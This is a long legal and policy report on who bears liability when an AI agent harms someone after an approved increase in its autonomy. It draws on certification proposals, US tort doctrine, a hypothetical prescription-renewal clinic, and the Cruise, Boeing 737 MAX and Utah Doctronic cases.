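# Who is liable when an AI system causes harm after its autonomy limit was raised with approval

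## What an authorized increase in autonomy is, and who can be held liable after it

AI agents are software systems, built around one or more AI models, that produce text and also take actions such as paying invoices, changing code and steering vehicles. The companies that build and use them usually restrict what they may do without a person's approval. As the agents improve, those companies want to loosen the restriction, and in some fields a private tester or a public body must agree first. If an agent hurts someone while acting under the approved, looser restriction, the injured person may seek compensation from the company that built it, the organization that used it, the body that tested it or the authority that allowed it, and each of them can blame the others. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that run on AI models, gives the case of a highly autonomous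 robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake, and asks who is to blame and how anyone would collect damages.

Very little law addresses the question directly. In 2026, many American states introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed when the law and consulting firm Manatt published its mid-year review, *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Lawyers therefore argue from general accident law and from older rules about approved drugs, medical devices, aircraft and vehicles. How far those older rules apply to AI is disputed.

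### The autonomy limit and how it goes up

An AI system's autonomy limit is the limit on what it may do without a person's prior consent. It can restrict the kind of action (the system may draft an email but not send it), the value at stake (it may pay invoices up to $500) or the place (it may drive only inside the city).

The developer, the company that builds and updates the system, can raise the limit with a software update. Suppose an accounting agent has always asked before paying a new supplier, and after an update it pays without asking, though the firm using it changed nothing. That firm is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to work. It can also raise the limit by changing a permission setting, such as lifting the payment ceiling from $500 to $20,000, without any change to the software. The limit also goes up when someone expands the area or the list of tasks for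 which the system has permission, as when a driverless taxi company is allowed to serve the airport. The cars may run the same software with the same settings but face new conditions. The type of change will matter in court because a different party made the change in each case.

An increase in an AI system's autonomy limit is authorized when a certifier or a public authority with the power to approve it has done so. A certifier is a private body that tests or audits a system and attests that it meets a standard. The approving authority is the public body whose permission makes the increase lawful. Many increases have no such approval. For example, a programmer who lets a coding agent run commands without confirmation has raised its limit, and may do so without anyone outside the office knowing.

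Researchers do not agree on what autonomy measures. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of competing schemes, includes one that ranks systems by breadth, from those that perform a single automated task to those that perform every task without oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and low agency. The autonomy limit covers both supervision and tools, since removing a confirmation step or adding a tool can let a system do something it could not previously do alone.

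### How someone could certify a level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. Their five levels follow from the role left to the user:

- Operator: the person plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: both plan and work, and the person can take over at any moment.
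- Consultant: the agent leads and comes to the person for advice and preferences.
- Approver: the agent turns to the person only when it is stuck or when a consequential action needs a signature.
- Observer: the person can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

The proposal also includes an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and its surroundings. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own evaluations and either issue the certificate or ask the developer for revisions. Possible issuers under the proposal include government agencies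 such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the evaluation group METR, and commercial firms.

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" for testing an agent's autonomy level. The evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent alone. If the agent passes, it is an observer-level agent. If it fails, a standby helper approves or rejects its proposals in the next round, then also gives advice in the round after, then also joins in the work, until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to pass.

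An agent can be certified at a level of autonomy without having been found safe at that level, which matters for liability. The evaluation measures how little help the agent needs to succeed at a benchmark, and the autonomy case is a claim about its behavior. Feng and colleagues distinguish an autonomy case from a safety case, the established kind of argument that a system is safe in a given setting, although one may form part of the other. A patient could therefore be hurt by an agent that stayed within the limits of an accurate certificate.

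*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to certifying safety. It proposes that the certifier attest to an "operational envelope" that lists which actions the agent may take, in which domains it may reason, which conditions must always hold and which regulations bind its decisions. A run complies only if every step satisfies all four. Agents at higher autonomy levels face more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. The paper describes this last rule as a design requirement that nobody has derived from anything. Engineers choose the number of scenarios and the pass mark for each level, and an injured person would naturally look for carelessness in those choices.

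Under the scheme of Feng and colleagues, a new tool or environment, such as a tool that can manipulate a database or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, can invalidate a certificate because the agent may now behave differently. The developer must then repeat the certification procedure, perhaps faster if the change is small. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, relies on continuous checks. An agent earns a level for a class of tasks by meeting an evidence threshold, and is demoted automatically when its results in repeated tests or live use get worse, for example after a model upgrade. Automatic demotion is the more attractive design from a lawyer's point of view, because under a scheme that relies only on renewal, an agent can run for weeks on an approval given to an earlier version.

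### A clinic, a missed interaction and a $1 million loss

An invented case helps to compare the rules. A clinic in an American state uses an AI agent that drafts renewals of existing prescriptions, and a doctor reads and signs each one. A private testing company then certifies the agent, and the state approves a list of common drugs that it may renew alone. (Utah has a real pilot of this general kind. In its first phase, a physician still approves every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).) In the terms of Feng and colleagues, the doctor becomes something near an observer for the listed drugs and remains an approver for the rest. Some months later, the agent renews a drug for a patient to whom a specialist has since prescribed a second medicine. The agent misses an interaction between the two, and the patient suffers a loss of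 $1 million in treatment costs, earnings and pain.

Behind the same injury there can be quite different facts:

- The missed fault. The developer disclosed everything it knew and the clinic kept to the approved list, but the certifier's tests contained no case like this patient's.
- The hidden fault. The developer had seen the agent overlook such interactions in its own trials, and kept the results from the certifier and the state.
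- The off-list renewal. The clinic had switched on unsupervised renewals for drugs outside the approved list, and the harmful renewal was for one of them.

### What the patient would have to prove

The patient's claim would be in tort, the body of law that compensates people whom others have wrongfully injured. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023).

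The ordinary claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. Doctors owe the care and prudence usual in their profession. Developers owe a duty too. According to an analysis in Lawfare, frontier AI companies already owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The patient can therefore sue a developer without ever having dealt with it.

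While a doctor signs every renewal, the clinic's liability is fairly simple. Employers are generally liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, and a doctor who signs a dangerous renewal without reading it has probably been careless. (Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will rubber-stamp decisions in this way, so the signature may protect patients less than it appears to.) Once the agent renews alone, the patient can no longer point to a doctor's error, which would have been the easiest to prove. The patient has to show carelessness elsewhere, such as in the decision to switch the feature on or in thin monitoring afterwards.

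To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. This is difficult in claims against the certifier and the approving authority, because the patient would have to show that competent testing would have exposed the fault and that exposing it would have stopped the approval or changed its terms. For the missed fault, a certifier can reply that no reasonable set of tests would have included this combination of drugs.

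Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. Its best-known form is product liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a product that was defective when it was sold. The defect may be in how one item was made, in the design of the whole line or in the warnings. But the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) reports that many courts apply true strict liability only to manufacturing defects and judge design and warnings by something close to negligence. For design, most compare the safety benefit of an alternative with its cost. After an authorized increase, the earlier version in which a doctor signs is an alternative design that already exists. The patient will say that one signature would have prevented a $1 million injury. The developer will say that doctors' time is scarce, that late renewals also harm patients, and that the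 state weighed all this when it approved the list.

US courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a "product". Courts long held that software was not one because they considered it a service or a set of ideas, but some have moved away from that view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a federal district court let product claims proceed against a chatbot's developer over design features such as the alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed the parts based on the chatbot's expressions. It also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. A missing interaction check looks more like a design feature than an expression, so the patient has a decent argument. But suits over health-related AI are mostly at an early stage, and as of August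 2026 they had produced no findings on the merits. The European Union has settled the question in its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and extends liability to those who substantially modify it, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Unlike the developer, the clinic sells care, and American product law generally excludes services, so the patient would mostly argue negligence against the clinic. The timing rule can also make a product claim against the developer harder. If the defect must exist at the moment of sale, the developer can argue that it sold a sound drafting tool and that the clinic's later permission setting made it dangerous. That argument is much weaker if the developer's own update raised the limit.

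A patient may also be unable to say what went wrong inside the model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts apply a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence cases, like the one in product liability law that lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. This is still only a proposal.

### Dividing the loss

More than one defendant may be at fault, and the patient may be too, perhaps for leaving the second medicine off a form. If the patient is partly at fault, most states reduce the award by the patient's share of the fault, and a few bar the claim.

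The state's apportionment rule can matter more to what each defendant pays than the jury's division of fault. Suppose a patient is awarded $1 million, the jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the developer, 20 percent on the clinic and 10 percent on the certifier, and the developer is bankrupt. Under pure joint and several liability, each defendant who contributed to the harm can owe the whole amount, however small its share, as Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains. The patient can collect the full $1 million from the clinic, which must then seek reimbursement from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient gets $200,000 from the clinic and $100,000 from the certifier, and goes without the remaining $700,000. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability By State* lists Alabama under joint and several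 liability, and Alaska and Arizona under several liability. Most states now have a modified version, according to Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, which gives the rationale for the older rule of joint and several liability that leaving an innocent person unpaid is worse than overburdening a slightly responsible defendant who has money.

### What an approval can do to the claim

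So far this report has treated the state's approval as one fact among others, but it can affect liability much more than that. Its possible effects can be roughly ordered by strength.

| Effect of the approval | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| None | The jury does not hear of the approval, or must ignore it |
| Evidence of care | The jury hears of it and decides how much it is worth |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court must find for the defendant on the point (that the product was not defective, say) unless the patient proves the contrary |
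| Complete defense | The defendant wins by showing that it met the official requirements |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state-law claim |
| Immunity | The claim fails against that defendant even if it was careless |

American courts mostly treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care. Under what Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, calls the traditional position on defective design, a jury may hear that a product met the regulations and still find it defective. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes negligence in the same way, since reasonable conduct may have required further precautions. The rule rests on the idea that official standards set a minimum. In late 2023, however, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly declared compliance evidence inadmissible in product cases. This puts the state in a small minority, though Wittlin notes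 that it is not alone.

Colorado and Utah have statutes under which compliance creates a rebuttable presumption that a product is not defective, as Law Journal Newsletters (2017) reports. Wisconsin's statute covers strict liability but not negligence or breach of warranty. In a single Wisconsin lawsuit, an approval might therefore give the developer a presumption in its favor on the strict liability claim but only some helpful evidence on the negligence claim. The clinic might get nothing from such a statute because it sells no product. The American Legislative Exchange Council's *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislators, offers a presumption as its second option, alongside one with stronger protection.

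Complete defenses are rare in judge-made law. Law Journal Newsletters cites a 2006 Idaho decision in which compliance with a federal rule on flammable clothing barred the claim. Legislatures have been more willing to create such defenses, especially for drugs. *Product Defense And FDA Compliance*, an older survey, sorts the state statutes into four groups, two of which bar only punitive damages, the extra sum awarded to punish outrageous conduct. Such a rule does not belong on the scale, because it would not reduce the patient's $1 million. It would matter mainly where the fault was hidden.

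People in this debate also use two other terms for this kind of protection. A compliance defense is any rule that lets a defendant avoid or reduce liability by showing that it met official safety requirements. A safe harbor is a statutory protection for those who meet stated conditions, such as holding a certificate. It may be a presumption, a complete defense or an immunity, depending on the statute's wording.

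Only federal law can preempt a state claim. Congress may displace state claims expressly, or a court may find that the claim conflicts with federal law or that Congress meant to regulate the whole field exclusively. Chambers notes that defendants raise preemption most often in cases about prescription drugs and motor vehicles. The state approval in the clinic example therefore cannot preempt a claim, though federal clearance of the same software conceivably could. Immunity usually depends on who the defendant is, and it chiefly protects public bodies. The Federal Tort Claims Act sets out when people may sue the federal government.

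An approval also covers only what the authority approved, so the off-list renewal differs greatly from the other two variants. The clinic cannot rely on a list it ignored, and it may be worse off than if there had been no list. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* describes an old common-law rule that breaking a safety standard is negligence in itself, while meeting one is only evidence of care. Chambers says more cautiously that a manufacturer's breach of federal standards can be evidence of carelessness. If a court gave a state-approved drug list the force of a safety regulation, the patient could prove the clinic's carelessness with little more than the list and the prescription, and would then have to prove only causation and the amount of the loss.

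## What happened when approved expansions of automation caused harm

Three real episodes resemble the clinic's case. A driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco less than two months after a regulator widened the company's permit. Two Boeing airliners crashed after the manufacturer gave flight software more control over the tail. That software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, so the case is only an analogy. Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions alone, in stages, and no injury has been publicly reported so far.

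### Cruise in San Francisco

By the summer of 2023, Cruise, the driverless-car company controlled by General Motors, could offer free driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, but it could charge for them only at night and in part of the city. On August 10, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge throughout the city at any hour. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had issued a separate permit covering the cars' safety on the road.

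The commissioners had the company's own safety plan and trip data, the DMV's permit, and strong objections from the city, whose fire department had logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted yes but conceded that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

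On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact, and the car began a routine pullover toward the curb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. She was seriously hurt. The human driver fled. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

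Cruise's account of the crash to regulators did it more legal damage than the crash itself. Its first written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only footage ending at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had played, or tried to play, the whole video over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging to officials who might have missed it. The CPUC learned of the dragging about two weeks late. On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented their safety. The same day, the CPUC suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise.

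Cruise paid three penalties totaling about $2.1 million, all concerning its reporting. It paid $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC and $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The injured woman settled privately for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports in May 2024. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash is at most part of the explanation.

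The CPUC and the DMV paid nothing, and the woman is not publicly known to have brought a claim against either. Such a claim would have been weak on causation. The commission had extended the right to charge fares, but the same car could lawfully have driven down the same street that evening under the older permission. The causal link is stronger in the clinic example, where the state's approval removed the doctor.

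### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply, by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In Boeing's early design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed maneuvers, when two different kinds of measurement both indicated trouble, and it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the requirement for one of the two measurements, and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees per activation. After that, one faulty sensor on the outside of the aircraft could activate MCAS repeatedly while the pilots tried to bring the nose up.

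The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in March 2017. In a 2020 review, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff had known about the revised MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they had not. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, had asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual when those officials knew only about the milder version. He later learned of the expansion and did not correct them, according to the facts Boeing admitted in its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

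Boeing employees also did much of the certifying. The FAA lets a manufacturer's own staff make findings of compliance on its behalf. According to the inspector general, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX by late 2016. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of that test and did not tell the agency. In this report's terms, they were doing a certifier's work while employed by the developer. A later section covers whether a certifier can be sued for careless work.

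A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software for MCAS, an automated flight-control system. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. In both accidents, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS.

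The criminal case against Boeing took almost five years. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion. Most of that, $1.77 billion, went to airlines that had lost the use of their aircraft. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, and $500 million went to the families of the dead. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement and negotiated a guilty plea, which a federal judge in Texas rejected. In 2025 the department dropped the charge under a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families. The judge openly expressed misgivings but dismissed the case in November 2025, and some families challenged the dismissal. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, over the deception, and a jury acquitted him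 in 2022.

Boeing also settled most of the families' civil claims, largely in confidence. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensatory damages over the Ethiopian crash, and in exchange the families gave up punitive damages. The remaining trials were therefore about how much Boeing owed. In the first to reach a verdict, in Chicago in November 2025, the jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger. Because Boeing had conceded liability, no jury had to decide how much the FAA's certificate should count in its favor.

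No publicly known judgment or settlement has required the FAA to compensate the families. Federal rules on government immunity make such claims very hard to win. The FAA faced political consequences instead. Congress held hearings and, in December 2020, passed a law that tightened supervision of the delegated staff.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah's program is the closest match to the clinic and best shows how a public authority writes liability terms before anyone is hurt. Doctronic, a telehealth company, built an AI system that checks a patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of drugs at 192, for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The system may not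 start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list includes blood thinners such as apixaban, with which a missed interaction can be dangerous.

State and federal law do not ordinarily let software refill prescriptions autonomously. Utah officials waived the state requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service to date. Doctronic therefore has little basis for a preemption defense.

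#### The stages

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is still titled a draft, raises the AI's autonomy limit in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review every one afterwards. After that, doctors check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent.

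The state has since changed the test for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move. Under the previous single count, common blood pressure pills could have supplied most of the 250 cases, allowing rarely requested drugs into the second phase with almost no testing. The state also removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

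Outside accounts of the stages disagree. Soon after launch, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described autonomous handling after the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10 percent of cases, but the signed agreement requires review of all of them. A patient injured in that phase would want to know which version was in force, because a doctor who skipped a promised review would be much easier to blame than one who was never supposed to do one.

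#### The waiver and the named doctor

Under the waiver, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It makes a similar promise to any doctor who is involved only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. That second promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". The standards may be unchanged, but the division has agreed not to enforce several of them against these doctors.

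Unlike the patient in the clinic example, this patient can sue a doctor even after the AI begins renewing prescriptions alone, because every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name. But the name on a prescription does not prove that the doctor was careless. If the protocol tells the doctor to review a renewal a week later, and the patient is hurt on the second day, the doctor may have done everything the state required.

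Many clinicians would object to being that defendant. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers about scenarios in which an AI prescription had a bad outcome. The respondents assigned more responsibility to organizations, such as health systems and AI companies, than to individuals. They accepted more of it themselves when the AI had communicated its uncertainty and referred the case to a clinician. Support for autonomous prescribing was highest, at only 23.5 percent, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. The respondents were recruited through email lists, and their opinions do not bind a court, but the results suggest that companies may find it hard to recruit doctors to lend their names.

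#### Who carries the loss under the agreement

The agreement waives no remedy available to people harmed by Doctronic's AI, and it preserves any legal claims users and third parties have against the company. Doctronic agrees to hold the state office and the licensing division harmless from claims arising out of the program. If a patient managed to sue the approving authority and win, the authority could recover the damages from Doctronic, if the company had the money.

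Another clause defines the state's permission as "a grant of regulatory mitigation only", not an endorsement or approval of the technology. This clause would hurt a company that offered the permission in court as evidence of care. Utah appears to have given its approval one of the weakest effects described in the previous section, although a judge could still admit the state's review as part of the facts. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) concludes that the later pilots' agreements likewise give neither the companies nor their clinicians a liability shield, and do not change the professional standard of care.

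The position on insurance is less clear. The 2025 agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but doesn't specify a policy or an amount. Under the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the program must carry malpractice insurance that expressly covers AI-related risks, or insure themselves, before they enroll a patient. They also may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms. Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that holds the AI to a doctor's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but none of these sources gives the policy's limit. The option to self-insure is the weak point, because a young company that insures itself can pay claims only from whatever funds it has left.

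Officials seem to have noticed that the early terms left liability unclear. Utah's slides on the pilot's early data list updates to its terms and conditions "to clarify liability". FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that when the state announced three more clinical pilots in October 2026, it described one of them, August AI's refill program, as having clearer liability provisions.

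#### Results and complaints

No patient injury has been publicly reported in the Doctronic pilot. About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Accounts of the pilot from later in 2026 also mention no injured patients.

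This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the AI has not yet worked alone. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In October 2026, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, on the Hungarian news site Origo, also described doctors approving every renewal. Utah has authorized a higher autonomy limit, but according to the available accounts, nobody has used it yet. The first 12-month term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

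The early figures give some idea of how autonomous renewal would work. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate for 97 percent of the recommendations. If the system had been sending prescriptions straight to pharmacies, about 30 in every 1,000 would have been renewals that neither doctor would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. Most of these would probably have harmed nobody, since the office's status report rated the disagreements it had seen as "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

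Doctors also found errors in the other direction, judging the AI overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew and passed to them. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would increase the number of renewals the AI issues without changing the drug list or the phase, and a plaintiff's lawyer would ask about this sort of developer update first.

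Doctronic's original agreement lists agreement between AI and doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The state was stricter with Nolla Health, an acne-treatment company in the October 2026 group. Before Nolla's AI can move to lighter review, it must match the doctors at least 95 percent of the time and miss none of the conditions that require it to stop, according to Holland & Knight. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall short of that figure and its 97 percent would clear it, so whether Doctronic would meet the agreement standard depends on whether a second doctor's opinion counts.

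The complaints have come mainly from doctors. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This reply is reasonable for the first phase but does not address the board's concern about the later ones. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. The state has since set up a working group with the board and now sends new proposals to outside evaluators.

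These letters could matter in a lawsuit if an unsupervised renewal hurts a patient, because the state and the company will both have had written warning from the body that licenses the state's doctors.

### Other harm in 2025 and 2026

In a more recent road traffic case, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The CPUC had opened the area to the company's paid service in 2024. The child's injuries were reportedly minor, and NHTSA opened an investigation. There is no well-known case from either year in which an AI agent outside transport, such as one that prescribes medication or makes payments, injured someone after a certifier or authority had formally raised its limit. Few such agents have had any formal approval, and private settlements would keep some injuries from becoming public.

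### Who paid

| | Cruise | Boeing 737 MAX | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was expanded | Paid driverless rides, to the whole city at all hours | MCAS, to low speeds and larger stabilizer movements | Prescription renewal, in stages, to no prior review by a doctor |
| Who approved | CPUC, with a separate DMV safety permit | FAA, partly through Boeing staff | State AI office and licensing division |
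| What the approver lacked | Data to compare the cars with human drivers | A shared understanding of the stronger MCAS | Evidence from unsupervised use |
| Harm | One pedestrian seriously injured | 346 deaths | None publicly reported |
| Who paid the injured | Cruise, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | Boeing, through two funds and mostly confidential settlements | Nobody yet; the agreement points to Doctronic |
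| Official penalties | About $2.1 million | $243.6 million in 2021 and the same again in 2025 | None found |
| Cost to the approver | No known payment | No known payment; Congress tightened the rules | The company has agreed to cover claims |

In both cases with injuries, the developer paid and the approving authority did not. These cases do not establish that official approval gives a developer no protection, because Cruise settled and Boeing conceded liability for the Ethiopian crash, so no court ruled on whether the approval affected liability. Each company also had reasons to settle unrelated to the law on approvals, since a trial would have put its dealings with regulators in front of a jury.

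Those dealings make both cases unusual. The criminal charge against Boeing concerned what its pilots hid from the FAA before the approval, much like the clinic's hidden fault. Cruise's penalties concerned what it left out after the injury, and nobody has shown that it deceived the CPUC before the August vote. Neither case shows what happens to a developer that told the approver everything and still hurt someone, which is the situation that matters most to a cautious company deciding whether to ask for a higher limit.

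Both companies could also afford to pay. General Motors backed Cruise, and Boeing absorbed billions of dollars in losses and kept building aircraft. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Covering the patient's $1 million loss in the clinic example would take all the revenue from 250,000 renewals.

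## The view that the developer and the deployer answer whether or not the increase was approved

The Cruise and Boeing cases left open what an honest company owes after an approved increase in autonomy. One of the main views is that it owes exactly what it would have owed without the approval. The developer and the deployer stay liable under ordinary law, and the approval is at most evidence that they took care. Supporters of this view accept approvals but treat an official standard as a minimum, and they want courts to remain free to find that a company should have done more.

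### Why approval should count only as a minimum

The companies know more about the system than anyone who approves it. A certifier may see the clinic's prescription agent for only a few weeks, on test cases, with whatever records the developer provides. The developer has records of the failed trials and the complaints from every clinic that uses the product, and the clinic knows how often its own staff has had to correct a renewal. Similarly, key FAA engineers did not know that Boeing had strengthened MCAS.

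The companies also control the system every day, whereas an approval is based on the system as it was on one date. Suppose that in the month before the patient's injury, pharmacists catch two similar interactions and phone the clinic about them. The state might learn of this from a quarterly report, but the clinic could require doctors' signatures again the same afternoon by changing the setting it used to raise the limit. Close supervision is hard even for the companies. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told a Senate subcommittee that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. An authority that meets the company a few times a year has much less chance of noticing a problem.

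If the agent handles 50,000 renewals a year and each used to take a doctor two minutes, the clinic saves almost 1,700 hours of doctors' time a year, worth about $200,000 at $120 an hour. The developer can charge more for an agent that saves this time. Other patients gain a little from faster renewals, but the injured patient bears a loss of $1 million unless somebody else pays.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argues from product liability. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents at the same hearing, on September 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that a company that makes a product recklessly should be held responsible when that product crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports his complaint that AI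 executives describe their products as out of control while avoiding responsibility for what those products do. That complaint applies more strongly to a company the more autonomous it says its agent is.

Some supporters of liability use it as a reason to have no regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, agrees with Hawley on liability but rejects that inference. The view described here also rejects it, because a company can be required to get permission before it raises a limit and still have to pay if raising it leads to someone being hurt.

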